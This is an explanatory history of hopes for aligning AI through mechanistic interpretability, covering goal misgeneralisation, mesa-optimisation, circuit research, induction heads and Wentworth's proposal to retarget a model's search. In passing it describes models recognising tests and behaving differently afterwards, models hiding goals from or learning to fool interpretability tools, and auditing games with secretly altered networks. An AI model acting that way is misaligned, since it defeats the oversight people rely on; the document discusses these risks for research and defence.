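# The rise and retreat of optimism about aligning AI through interpretability, 2018 to 2026

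## What would it mean to align an AI through its internals?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Between about 2018 and 2024, many researchers came to hope that interpretability would solve much of the alignment problem by letting people read a network's internals, check what goals it was pursuing, and perhaps rewrite them. From 2025, leading teams at the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic lowered that aim and turned to more limited uses of similar methods. Most of this work is in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify a network's internal parts and what they compute.

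### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them repeatedly with its parameters, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero). The result is the neuron's activation, though researchers also use the word for any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes while processing an input. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers have produced.

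Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In a transformer every piece of the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both read the stream and add their output to it:

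stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At the end, the stream is therefore the encoded text plus everything the layers have added. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sum lets researchers split the computation into the contributions of separate components.

Engineers choose such a network's design, its training data and a way of scoring its output, but nobody writes the rules it follows. The parameters start out random. A training program then scores the network's output, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this a vast number of times. As Barez and colleagues put it, people decide "how models learn, but not what they learn". The finished network may refuse requests and add numbers, but it has no line of code for either.

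Researchers can record every activation in a neural network and alter any of them, which no one can do with a living brain, but they lack a way to translate the activations into terms people understand. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several apparently unrelated things. This may happen because networks store more features (concepts or properties that the network represents) than they have neurons. Much of the field has therefore looked for features in directions, which are fixed patterns across many activations at once.

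### Learned goals

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent (a program that chooses actions), giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correctly specified, but the agent had learned something like "go right", which earned the same reward in training as "get the coin".

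A system's learned goal is the goal its behaviour competently pursues after training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people mostly care about things such as food and love, which used to go along with having descendants and now often do not. A couple who choose not to have children can still pursue food and love capably without pursuing descendants.

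This failure is distinct from a badly chosen reward, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems. It is also distinct from incompetence, and possibly worse, because in a new setting the agent competently pursues the wrong goal instead of getting stuck. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that if a system plans, a better model of the world may increase the harm by making it more effective at pursuing that goal.

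*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more specific idea. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search, though the person who designed it was one. Training is also an optimiser, since it searches through possible parameters. If training happens to produce a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective, which no programmer specifies. The paper calls matching the mesa-objective to the training objective the inner alignment problem, and matching the training objective to what people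 want the outer alignment problem.

Goal misgeneralisation is a claim about a system's behaviour, while mesa-optimisation, with which it is easily confused, is a claim about the algorithm inside the system. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count as a goal any task that a system's behaviour can be seen as performing well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" This behaviour can be described as a goal of asking at least one question before answering, without assuming that the network contains such a goal. So the CoinRun agent shows that training can produce the wrong learned goal, but it does not show that the network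 stores a goal that someone could find and replace.

Some methods reduce goal misgeneralisation without examining a model's internals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result resists goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly varied ones, though it did not reach the theoretical ideal in every case. Both methods need training situations in which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. Such situations are easy to design when the possible goals are reaching a coin and reaching a wall, but much harder to design for a general-purpose system, whose developers may not know what the rival goals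 are.

Testing has a similar weakness, because two networks can give the same answers on every test and compute them in quite different ways. Barez and colleagues also point to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can lead it to behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Researchers hoped interpretability would fill these gaps.

### Three hopes of different strength

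The most demanding hope is to fully reverse-engineer a network, explaining nearly all of its computation well enough to support strong claims about its safety. Anthropic's interpretability team historically worked mainly on an agenda of this kind, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the procedure as breaking the network into parts, explaining what each part does, and checking those explanations against the network. The approach is attractive because a complete account could show that a network lacks a dangerous capability, whereas behavioural tests can only show that it has one.

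A guarantee of that sort needs a lot to be true. The network has to divide into parts that people can describe, and connected sets of parts (circuits) have to carry out computations that people can follow, even though some of the network's concepts may have no human name. The account of how the network works has to leave out very little, because the unexplained part could contain the one computation that matters. People also have to be able to produce such an account for networks with billions of parameters, and to predict from it what the network will do in situations nobody has tried.

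Goal editing means changing what a trained system pursues by altering its internals, without retraining it. This requires far less coverage, since most of the network could stay unexplained. But it makes the strong assumption that something inside the network works as a goal, that researchers can locate it, and that it is separate enough from the network's skills to be changed without affecting them. Editing would be easiest in a mesa-optimiser with an explicit objective. If what looks like a goal is the joint effect of thousands of habits, there is no single thing to edit. Researchers also have to express the intended goal in the network's own terms, and the change has to hold in new situations.

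The most modest hope is for partial tools that help with particular safety tasks, such as flagging deceptive answers or making a test harder for the model to recognise. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach on behalf of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had come to see near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach". A partial tool can leave most of the network unexplained, but it must work on its task and add something that simpler methods, such as asking the model or reading its output, do not provide. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's head, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, summarised the idea as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other techniques to cover the gaps. That may be very useful, but it does not guarantee safety, particularly if the problem lies in what the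 tools miss.

Failure at one of these does not mean failure at the others. A lie detector could be worth having even if no network contains an editable goal, and people could successfully edit a goal while understanding little else about the network. A complete account of a network might show that it has no goal to edit.

### Reading and changing activations

The standard tool for reading activations is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. Suppose researchers want to test whether a language model's activations distinguish favourable film reviews from hostile ones. They run many labelled reviews through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a direction *w* that separates the two groups. For a new review with activations *h*, they multiply the matching entries of *h* and *w*, add up the products, and classify the review as favourable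 if the total is high.

If the probe works, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it to produce its answer. A probe can also detect the wrong property. In the CoinRun agent's training levels, the coin always stood next to the end wall, so a probe fitted on those levels to detect "the coin is near" could score just as well by detecting the wall. A more elaborate probe may also compute the property from other information in the activations. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, with comparisons that show how well a probe would do by chance.

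To find out whether a network uses what a probe has found, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the information by subtracting the part of the activations along the probe's direction, which leaves *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*, and then see whether the network's behaviour changes. They can swap in activations from a different input and see whether the output moves towards what that input would have produced. They can also steer the network by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations or subtracting it from them while the network runs. Steering matters so much to goal editing because it is both a test of an explanation and a practical way to control a model.

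Interventions can mislead too. If removing information from a network doesn't change its behaviour, the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. If behaviour does change, the removal may have damaged something else. A direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only way the network represents refusal, or even the main one. Barez and colleagues treat showing that an intervention changes behaviour as much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it, and they warn that even a well-tested mechanism does not ensure reliable control. This sets a high standard for goal editing, which has to change what a model pursues in every situation, not just push it towards an outcome in one experiment.

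### The main phases, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Phase |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Research on image networks grows into the "Circuits" programme, which treats networks as readable features joined by understandable algorithms |
| 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues name mesa-optimisation and the inner alignment problem |
| 2021–2022 | Experiments demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, and circuit research moves to language models |
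| 2023 | Experiments on a maze-playing agent and on language models raise hopes of goal editing |
| 2023–2024 | Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary entries, raise hopes of full reverse-engineering |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's team deprioritises sparse autoencoders and, on 1 December, sets out "pragmatic interpretability" |
| Autumn 2026 | Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reopens the question of whether individual neurons are readable |
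| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic's team describes its own shift towards present-day safety work |

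## Why did researchers come to think neural networks could be fully understood?

The hope of fully reverse-engineering a network grew out of work on image classifiers. In 2015 a Google team's attempts to see how these networks represent images led to DeepDream, a program that produced psychedelic pictures. Olah and Satyanarayan recount in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) that by 2017 the same techniques could show what individual neurons do.

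The main technique, feature visualisation, starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron respond more strongly. Photographs that activate a neuron are weaker evidence of what it detects, since they may share several properties. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gave the example of a neuron that responded to photographs of dogs' heads. It could have been detecting only snouts, or a kind of fur found on heads, but the visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head.

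*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined methods like this into interactive displays that helped people see why a network had made a decision. In 2018, Chris Olah, one of its authors, also began trying to explain neurons through their weights, the parameters that set how strongly one neuron affects another. This was more ambitious, because the weights contain everything a network has learned.

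### The three claims of the circuits programme

Two years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and often to single neurons.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. This is known as universality.

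"Zoom In", written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Universality had the least support. The team had seen similar curve detectors in four image networks but described this evidence as anecdotal. If universality held, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and reuse it. Otherwise, they might have to start again with every important new network.

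A forum post, also titled *Zoom In*, welcomed the claims as concrete and testable enough to build a field on. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Curve Detectors* that if every neuron was meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to "completely reverse engineering" neural networks. They already knew that not every neuron was meaningful, but they thought studying a few carefully could help settle how widely the idea held.

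### How the curve detectors work

"Curve Detectors" (2020) examined ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000. Each of the ten responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover nearly all angles. The network developed these neurons while learning to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, without being trained to detect curves.

The team visualised the neurons, rotated photographs and drew artificial curves. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron under study. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that neuron's total activation. The team suspected that noisy images and labelling mistakes explained the rest, partly because visualisations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

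The circuit behind these neurons builds curves out of simpler shapes. Neurons near the input detect edges, and the next layers combine edges into lines and cruder curves. Each of the ten curve detectors combines the outputs of these earlier neurons, using a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each one, with one weight per position in a small patch of the image. In the grid for an early curve detector with the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron's activation rises when the early detector finds a matching piece of curve at each point where the full curve should pass. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the activation. Rotating the same pattern of weights produces the other nine neurons, which greatly reduces how much there is to explain.

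In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this account by building the circuit themselves. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, following the explanation instead of copying the trained values. They then showed both versions artificial curves of many radii and angles. The handmade neurons responded much as the learned ones did, although they handled colour and texture less well. This was strong evidence for the account, because a mistaken one would probably not have produced a working detector. The result shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained circuit does nothing else. The trained circuit also has many smaller weights whose role the team could not explain.

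The researchers also tested their understanding by editing the network. When they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 began to misclassify animals that faced right. Olah reported that by 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of the network's neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in its early layers. He challenged the field to understand just one network completely, even if it took immense effort, because nobody had yet done so for any non-trivial network.

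### From image networks to language models

Language models needed new methods because they use attention heads, which InceptionV1 lacks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) began with transformers that had at most two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, with both attention heads and MLPs.

In a one-layer model of this kind, a head can link the current token (a word or part of a word) to an earlier one and raise the probability that a particular third token comes next. The team at Anthropic could calculate these three-token patterns directly from the weights, and the patterns explained some puzzling errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay", because one set of weights chooses which token to read and a separate set determines how that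 token changes the prediction. But the full table of effects for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. The team likened understanding the model to understanding a large database, since they knew how the algorithm worked but there was far too much content for anyone to keep in mind.

With two layers, one head can use what another has written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns, and named the second head in each pair an induction head. Given the tokens "blue lamp fell blue", such a pair predicts "lamp" as follows:

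1. At "lamp", a head in the first layer records that the previous token was "blue".
2. At the second "blue", the induction head looks for an earlier position with the record "the previous token was blue", and finds "lamp".
3. The induction head copies "lamp" to the output, making it a more likely next token.

The general rule is that when a token A appears again, the heads predict B, the token that followed it earlier (A B … A → B). The rule works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the heads cannot just be using memorised facts about which words go together.

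In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, to find out how much these heads contribute to in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning sharply improved. One-layer models normally showed neither change, but when the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, in-context learning improved there too.

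When the team removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was mainly correlational. Still, some heads in the largest model met the strict definition of an induction head and also matched words across English, French and German, which suggested that a simple copying mechanism could support more abstract abilities.

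The finding also mattered for alignment, because some researchers had worried that in-context learning might come from mesa-optimisation, an internal search that the network has learned to run. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this, and in small models they had found a much simpler mechanism. They said their ultimate motivation was the theory that reverse-engineering networks might help people be confident that the networks are safe.

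### Explaining a whole task

The next step was to explain everything a language model does to complete one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

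The researchers worked backwards from the output. They took the signal that one head sent to a later part of the network, replaced it with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They found a circuit with three main steps. Some heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared. A second group uses that information to turn the attention of a third group, the name mover heads, away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

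The circuit contains 26 heads, or 1.1% of the total when each head is counted once per position in the sentence, yet it does most of the task. But when the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally did not do this job took over. The circuit also failed their hardest tests, including one of whether it contained everything the model used. The researchers left the MLPs unexplained, even though the model could not do the task without those after the first layer.

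Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came closer to a complete account, but of a far smaller network. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, a little over 200,000 parameters in all, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 55 + 71 = 126, the answer is 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as addition on a circle instead of a straight line, and the network learned to treat it in much that way. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then does the following:

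1. It converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the angles *wa* and *wb*, which it stores as sines and cosines.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer.

With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores for five values of *k*. All five scores peak at the right answer and largely cancel out elsewhere.

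This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers replaced those scores with the formula's, the error on new sums fell. Removing the five frequencies made the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to get new ones right. They measured how far the algorithm had formed at each stage of training and found that it had grown steadily before accuracy jumped, after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This suggested that interpretability might help researchers predict sudden new abilities. But they needed the finished algorithm to construct their measures, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive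 such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages.

### From a few circuits to whole networks

In under three years, researchers had gone from explaining ten neurons in an image classifier to explaining most of how a language model performed a task. Some of the explanations had passed demanding tests, and induction heads, first found in two-layer models, had also been found in a model with 13 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues took their result as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models was feasible. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) supported the same view with a popular analogy, comparing a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which an engineer can turn back into readable code. If the analogy holds, understanding a large network mainly requires more of the same work.

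The examples were a poor guide to how much more could be explained, because researchers had picked behaviour that looked explainable. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple algorithm could solve it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it as a test bed, partly because the answer is a single token and therefore easy to score. Few of the things people want to know about a language model's goals are this simple or this easy to score. The nearly complete account was also of a network that did only one kind of sum, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the Fourier transforms its algorithm relies on are specific to that task. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress on MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in standard transformers.

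The amount of labour was another problem. The *Curve Detectors* team expected to spend a week on their ten neurons but spent months, and concluded that a complete investigation would fill a book. They answered the worry that this would take too long for a whole network by saying that the basics of a family of neurons were usually clear at a glance. Knowing the basics helps with making a rough map of a network, but a safety guarantee would need much more detail.

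Universality could have reduced the work of explaining each new network, but the evidence for it was mixed. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 rely on a different mechanism from the one in their own models. Later in 2023, as *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts, Zhong and colleagues showed that transformers trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms, named "Clock" and "Pizza", so an explanation of one network might not fit another, even one trained on the same simple problem.

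The most basic obstacle was that some neurons responded to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that they greatly complicate a circuit, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections. They suspected that networks spread features across shared neurons to save space, an idea they called superposition, though Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they had misread their main example. In 2020 they hoped either to "unfold" a trained network so that each feature had its own unit, or to train networks that did not mix features.

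## How was understanding a network supposed to make it aligned?

The circuits researchers had shown that people could explain parts of a network, but explaining a network does not make it safe. Between 2019 and 2023, alignment researchers proposed several ways to use such explanations to make models safe. Most involved checking a model or improving its training, while the boldest was to set the model's goal directly.

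### Olah's four routes

In 2019 Chris Olah led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team, and had published little about how its work might make advanced AI safer. After long discussions with him, Hubinger (2019) set out his own understanding of Olah's four-part answer in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

Olah thought auditing mattered most. Before releasing a model, its developers would examine its internals to find out what it had learned. If the model had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Hubinger called this a "mulligan", golf's term for a shot replayed without penalty. The Clarity team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then tried to work out what had changed, using only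 interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably. Hubinger added that audits would help mainly when the model was not trying to deceive its auditors.

The next route was deliberate design, in which engineers would improve models by understanding why they work instead of by trial and error. Olah expected this to change attitudes too. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge, they will notice when nobody has. He accepted that better understanding would probably also speed up AI progress, but was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh this.

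Interpretability could also let people give feedback on a model's reasoning. Training normally scores only a model's output, but with good enough tools people could also score how the model reached it. This might catch a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. But training a model to look good to a tool may teach it to fool the tool, as Olah and his co-authors had already warned in 2018. The Clarity team was developing a related method, model diffing, which compares models to find how their concepts differ. Hubinger suggested using it to follow how a model changes during training.

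The fourth route was microscope AI, a term that Nick Cammarata had coined. Developers would train a model to predict data, use interpretability to find out what it had learned, and leave people to act on that knowledge, so the model would never act in the world. Olah contrasted this with how people use Google Translate, which is to get translations rather than to study the knowledge of languages inside it. He agreed that AI agents would probably outcompete microscopes, so he placed most of his hopes in the other routes.

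All of this required interpretability to keep working as models became more powerful, and Olah was unusual in expecting that it would. He thought people could translate a network into code they understood, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, and he thought this was because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need. He expected concepts to become clearer again as models improved, until models passed human level and began to use concepts unfamiliar to people. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older image classifier, though this is weak evidence about systems that plan.

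### Retargeting the search

An audit can show developers that they need to start again, but it does not repair the model they have. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using interpretability tools to align the model directly, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". He had noticed that people with complicated alignment schemes often said their scheme would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argued that anyone who had such tools could skip the schemes.

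It rests on two assumptions. One is that the model has an internal concept of a suitable target, such as human values, what its user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to let people correct it). This depends on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that the closer a model's concepts are to human ones, the less data people should need to specify a target for it.

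The other assumption is that the model is a particular kind of mesa-optimiser, one that contains a general-purpose search process. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defined this as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process can be retargeted because the goal is one of its inputs.

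Given both assumptions, there are three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept of the alignment target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the target.

Suppose, for example, that a route planner stores a map and has a slot for the destination. It searches for the shortest route from the station to whatever place is in the slot. On the map, the station is 3 km from the bridge and 4 km from the market. The airport is 5 km beyond the bridge, and the hospital is 2 km from the market and 6 km from the bridge. With the airport in the slot, the planner returns the 8 km route over the bridge. If someone overwrites the slot with the planner's own code for the hospital, it returns the 6 km route through the market. The map and the search stay the same. The person making the change has to find the slot and the code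 for the hospital, but does not need to understand the rest of the planner.

If a mesa-optimiser worked like this, retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem by replacing whatever objective training had produced with one that people had chosen. Wentworth considered this the proposal's main attraction. He thought that many alignment schemes only moved the hard part of the problem around, and that this one eliminated a hard part.

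He acknowledged that people would still have to choose the right target, which is the outer alignment problem. He also did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The first step would probably be more like writing the target in the model's own language of concepts than picking a concept from a list. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". Developers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly while it was still forming during training, so that the model did not become misaligned before they intervened.

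Wentworth argued that if an assumption was false, other alignment schemes would probably run into trouble too, and that a model without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway. But the second point holds only if dangerous intelligence needs such a search, and a network might instead pursue a bad goal capably through learned habits.

### Would there be a search to retarget?

Wentworth wrote his follow-up partly to correct the many readers who took "search" to mean producing lots of complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is hopelessly slow for large problems. His example was someone planning a trip to the grocery store. Their calendar is nearly full, so they first look for a free time, preferably late in the day so that they can take frozen food straight home. There are a dozen stores around, so they can wait and pick one near wherever they will be. They begin with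 the tightest constraint, which rules out most possibilities at once, and then solve the smaller problems that remain, without ever comparing complete plans.

Wentworth expected training to produce something like this because it favours simple solutions that work in many situations. The commenter Thane Ruthenis added another reason, which Wentworth accepted: agents often face problems unlike any they have met before, so memorised answers are not enough. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, moved substantially towards Wentworth's view but thought part of the argument applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not to transformers. Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition seemed to cover standard mathematical procedures that most people would not call search, and *Searching for Search* (2022) concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Experiments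 on whether trained networks contain such a process mostly came later.

The most detailed challenge came from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He agreed that the proposal was worth considering, but he doubted that the systems people cared about would run a retargetable search. He considered this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also pointed out that a model able to perform 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or even a million, and choose the best, but then most of the work is in deciding which plans to consider. Replacing the goal used in the final choice would not change how the model makes that decision.

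Wentworth answered that search does not have to be brute force, and gave the example of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* adds the distance travelled so far on each partial route to an estimate of the distance left, and explores the route with the lowest total first. The estimate is a heuristic, which keeps the search away from unpromising options. Shah replied that this made retargeting harder, because people would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and good heuristics are highly specific to a goal.

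Suppose someone has put the hospital in the route planner's destination slot, but the planner's estimates come from a stored table of distances to the airport. The table below compares those estimates with ones the planner recalculates for the hospital using straight-line distances.

| First stop | Distance so far | Stored estimate to airport | Total | Recalculated estimate to hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
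| Bridge | 3 km | 5 km | 8 km | 5 km | 8 km |
| Market | 4 km | 9 km | 13 km | 2 km | 6 km |

With the stored estimates, the planner explores the bridge and then the airport before it tries the market. It still finds the hospital because this map is tiny, but on a map with millions of roads it could spend all its time searching in the wrong direction. With the recalculated estimates, it tries the market first.

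Wentworth thought a general-purpose search would recalculate if its goal changed. One way to produce a heuristic is to ignore some of the problem's constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful estimate of the real distance, and the same method works for any two points in the maze. He argued that heuristics like this depend largely on the environment and not on the goal, so they would still work for a new goal.

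Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole AI is a search for a single goal, and he saw no reason why training would not fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. In the other, the AI sets itself smaller goals and runs a search for each, so the part that chooses those goals most needs aligning. Wentworth had the second design in mind, but he expected the search to choose many of the smaller goals itself, by calling itself to solve parts of the problem. For example, a planner on its way to the hospital might search for a petrol station. Retargeting would change only the "outermost call", the one that all the others serve, and the system could still set smaller goals as before.

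They also disagreed about how easily a person's search could be retargeted. Shah did not expect it to be easy in an adult, even for someone who fully understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought it could be done, since people already take on many kinds of jobs and work out how to do them. But he said most people rarely use this ability and act mostly on habits and ready-made answers, so someone with a hardwired goal would pursue it with a single-mindedness unlike a normal human's. If a neural network also acts mostly on stored habits, retargeting its search might change little of what it does.

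By the end, Shah accepted that a network could have the design Wentworth described and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to what they were trained on, with search playing a minor part. Neither cited an experiment on a trained network, so their disagreement was between different expectations of what training produces.

Another commenter pressed the point about heuristics with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with highly specialised ways of judging whether a move will help it win. If someone gave it a new goal concerning the number of pawns it has, those judgements would no longer apply, and its stored endgame solutions would be useless. By the same argument, an AI with a concept of human values might still be bad at working out which actions would promote them, and might lose out to AIs with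 more specialised skills. In reply, one commenter credited Wentworth with the argument that the AIs worth worrying about are those that generalise well, so their methods should transfer to new goals. That commenter admitted that a retargeted AI might be less efficient but expected it to be good enough, especially if people could retarget every relevant system. The objector thought the loss of efficiency could matter even under moderate competition.

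### Weak tools and hidden goals

Shah's other reason for preferring more complicated schemes was that they can use weak interpretability. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. Even if the tools could only confirm that certain neurons are active, a debater might be able to use them to show that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting gains nothing from such tools, because it needs people to find both the search process and the target concept. Wentworth agreed that the choice between the approaches depended on this and on whether a retargetable search exists. His proposal therefore offered more than the alternatives if interpretability succeeded, but less if it only partly succeeded.

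A deceptive model could also hide its goal from the tools. One commenter raised this objection with Wentworth. Another suggested running the tools almost continuously from the start of training, to find a goal before the model could conceal it. This fits with Wentworth's own suggestion of retargeting a search while it is still forming. Running the tools that often would probably be very expensive, and they would have to recognise a half-formed goal.

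In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth's hopeful scenario still includes looking through an AI's concepts for a good target and then retargeting its search. But he first wanted researchers to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, so that interpretability would work reliably in new situations.

### The critics of 2023

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, asked how useful existing tools were, whereas Wentworth had asked what people could do with excellent ones. Casper's twelve-post series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), starts from the observation that a large amount of interpretability research had led to few engineering applications. He wanted researchers to judge their tools by whether they helped with practical tasks, such as predicting how a model would handle unusual inputs or changing what it did. He also wanted them to compare interpretability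 with every other method for the same task, without giving it credit for being difficult or interesting.

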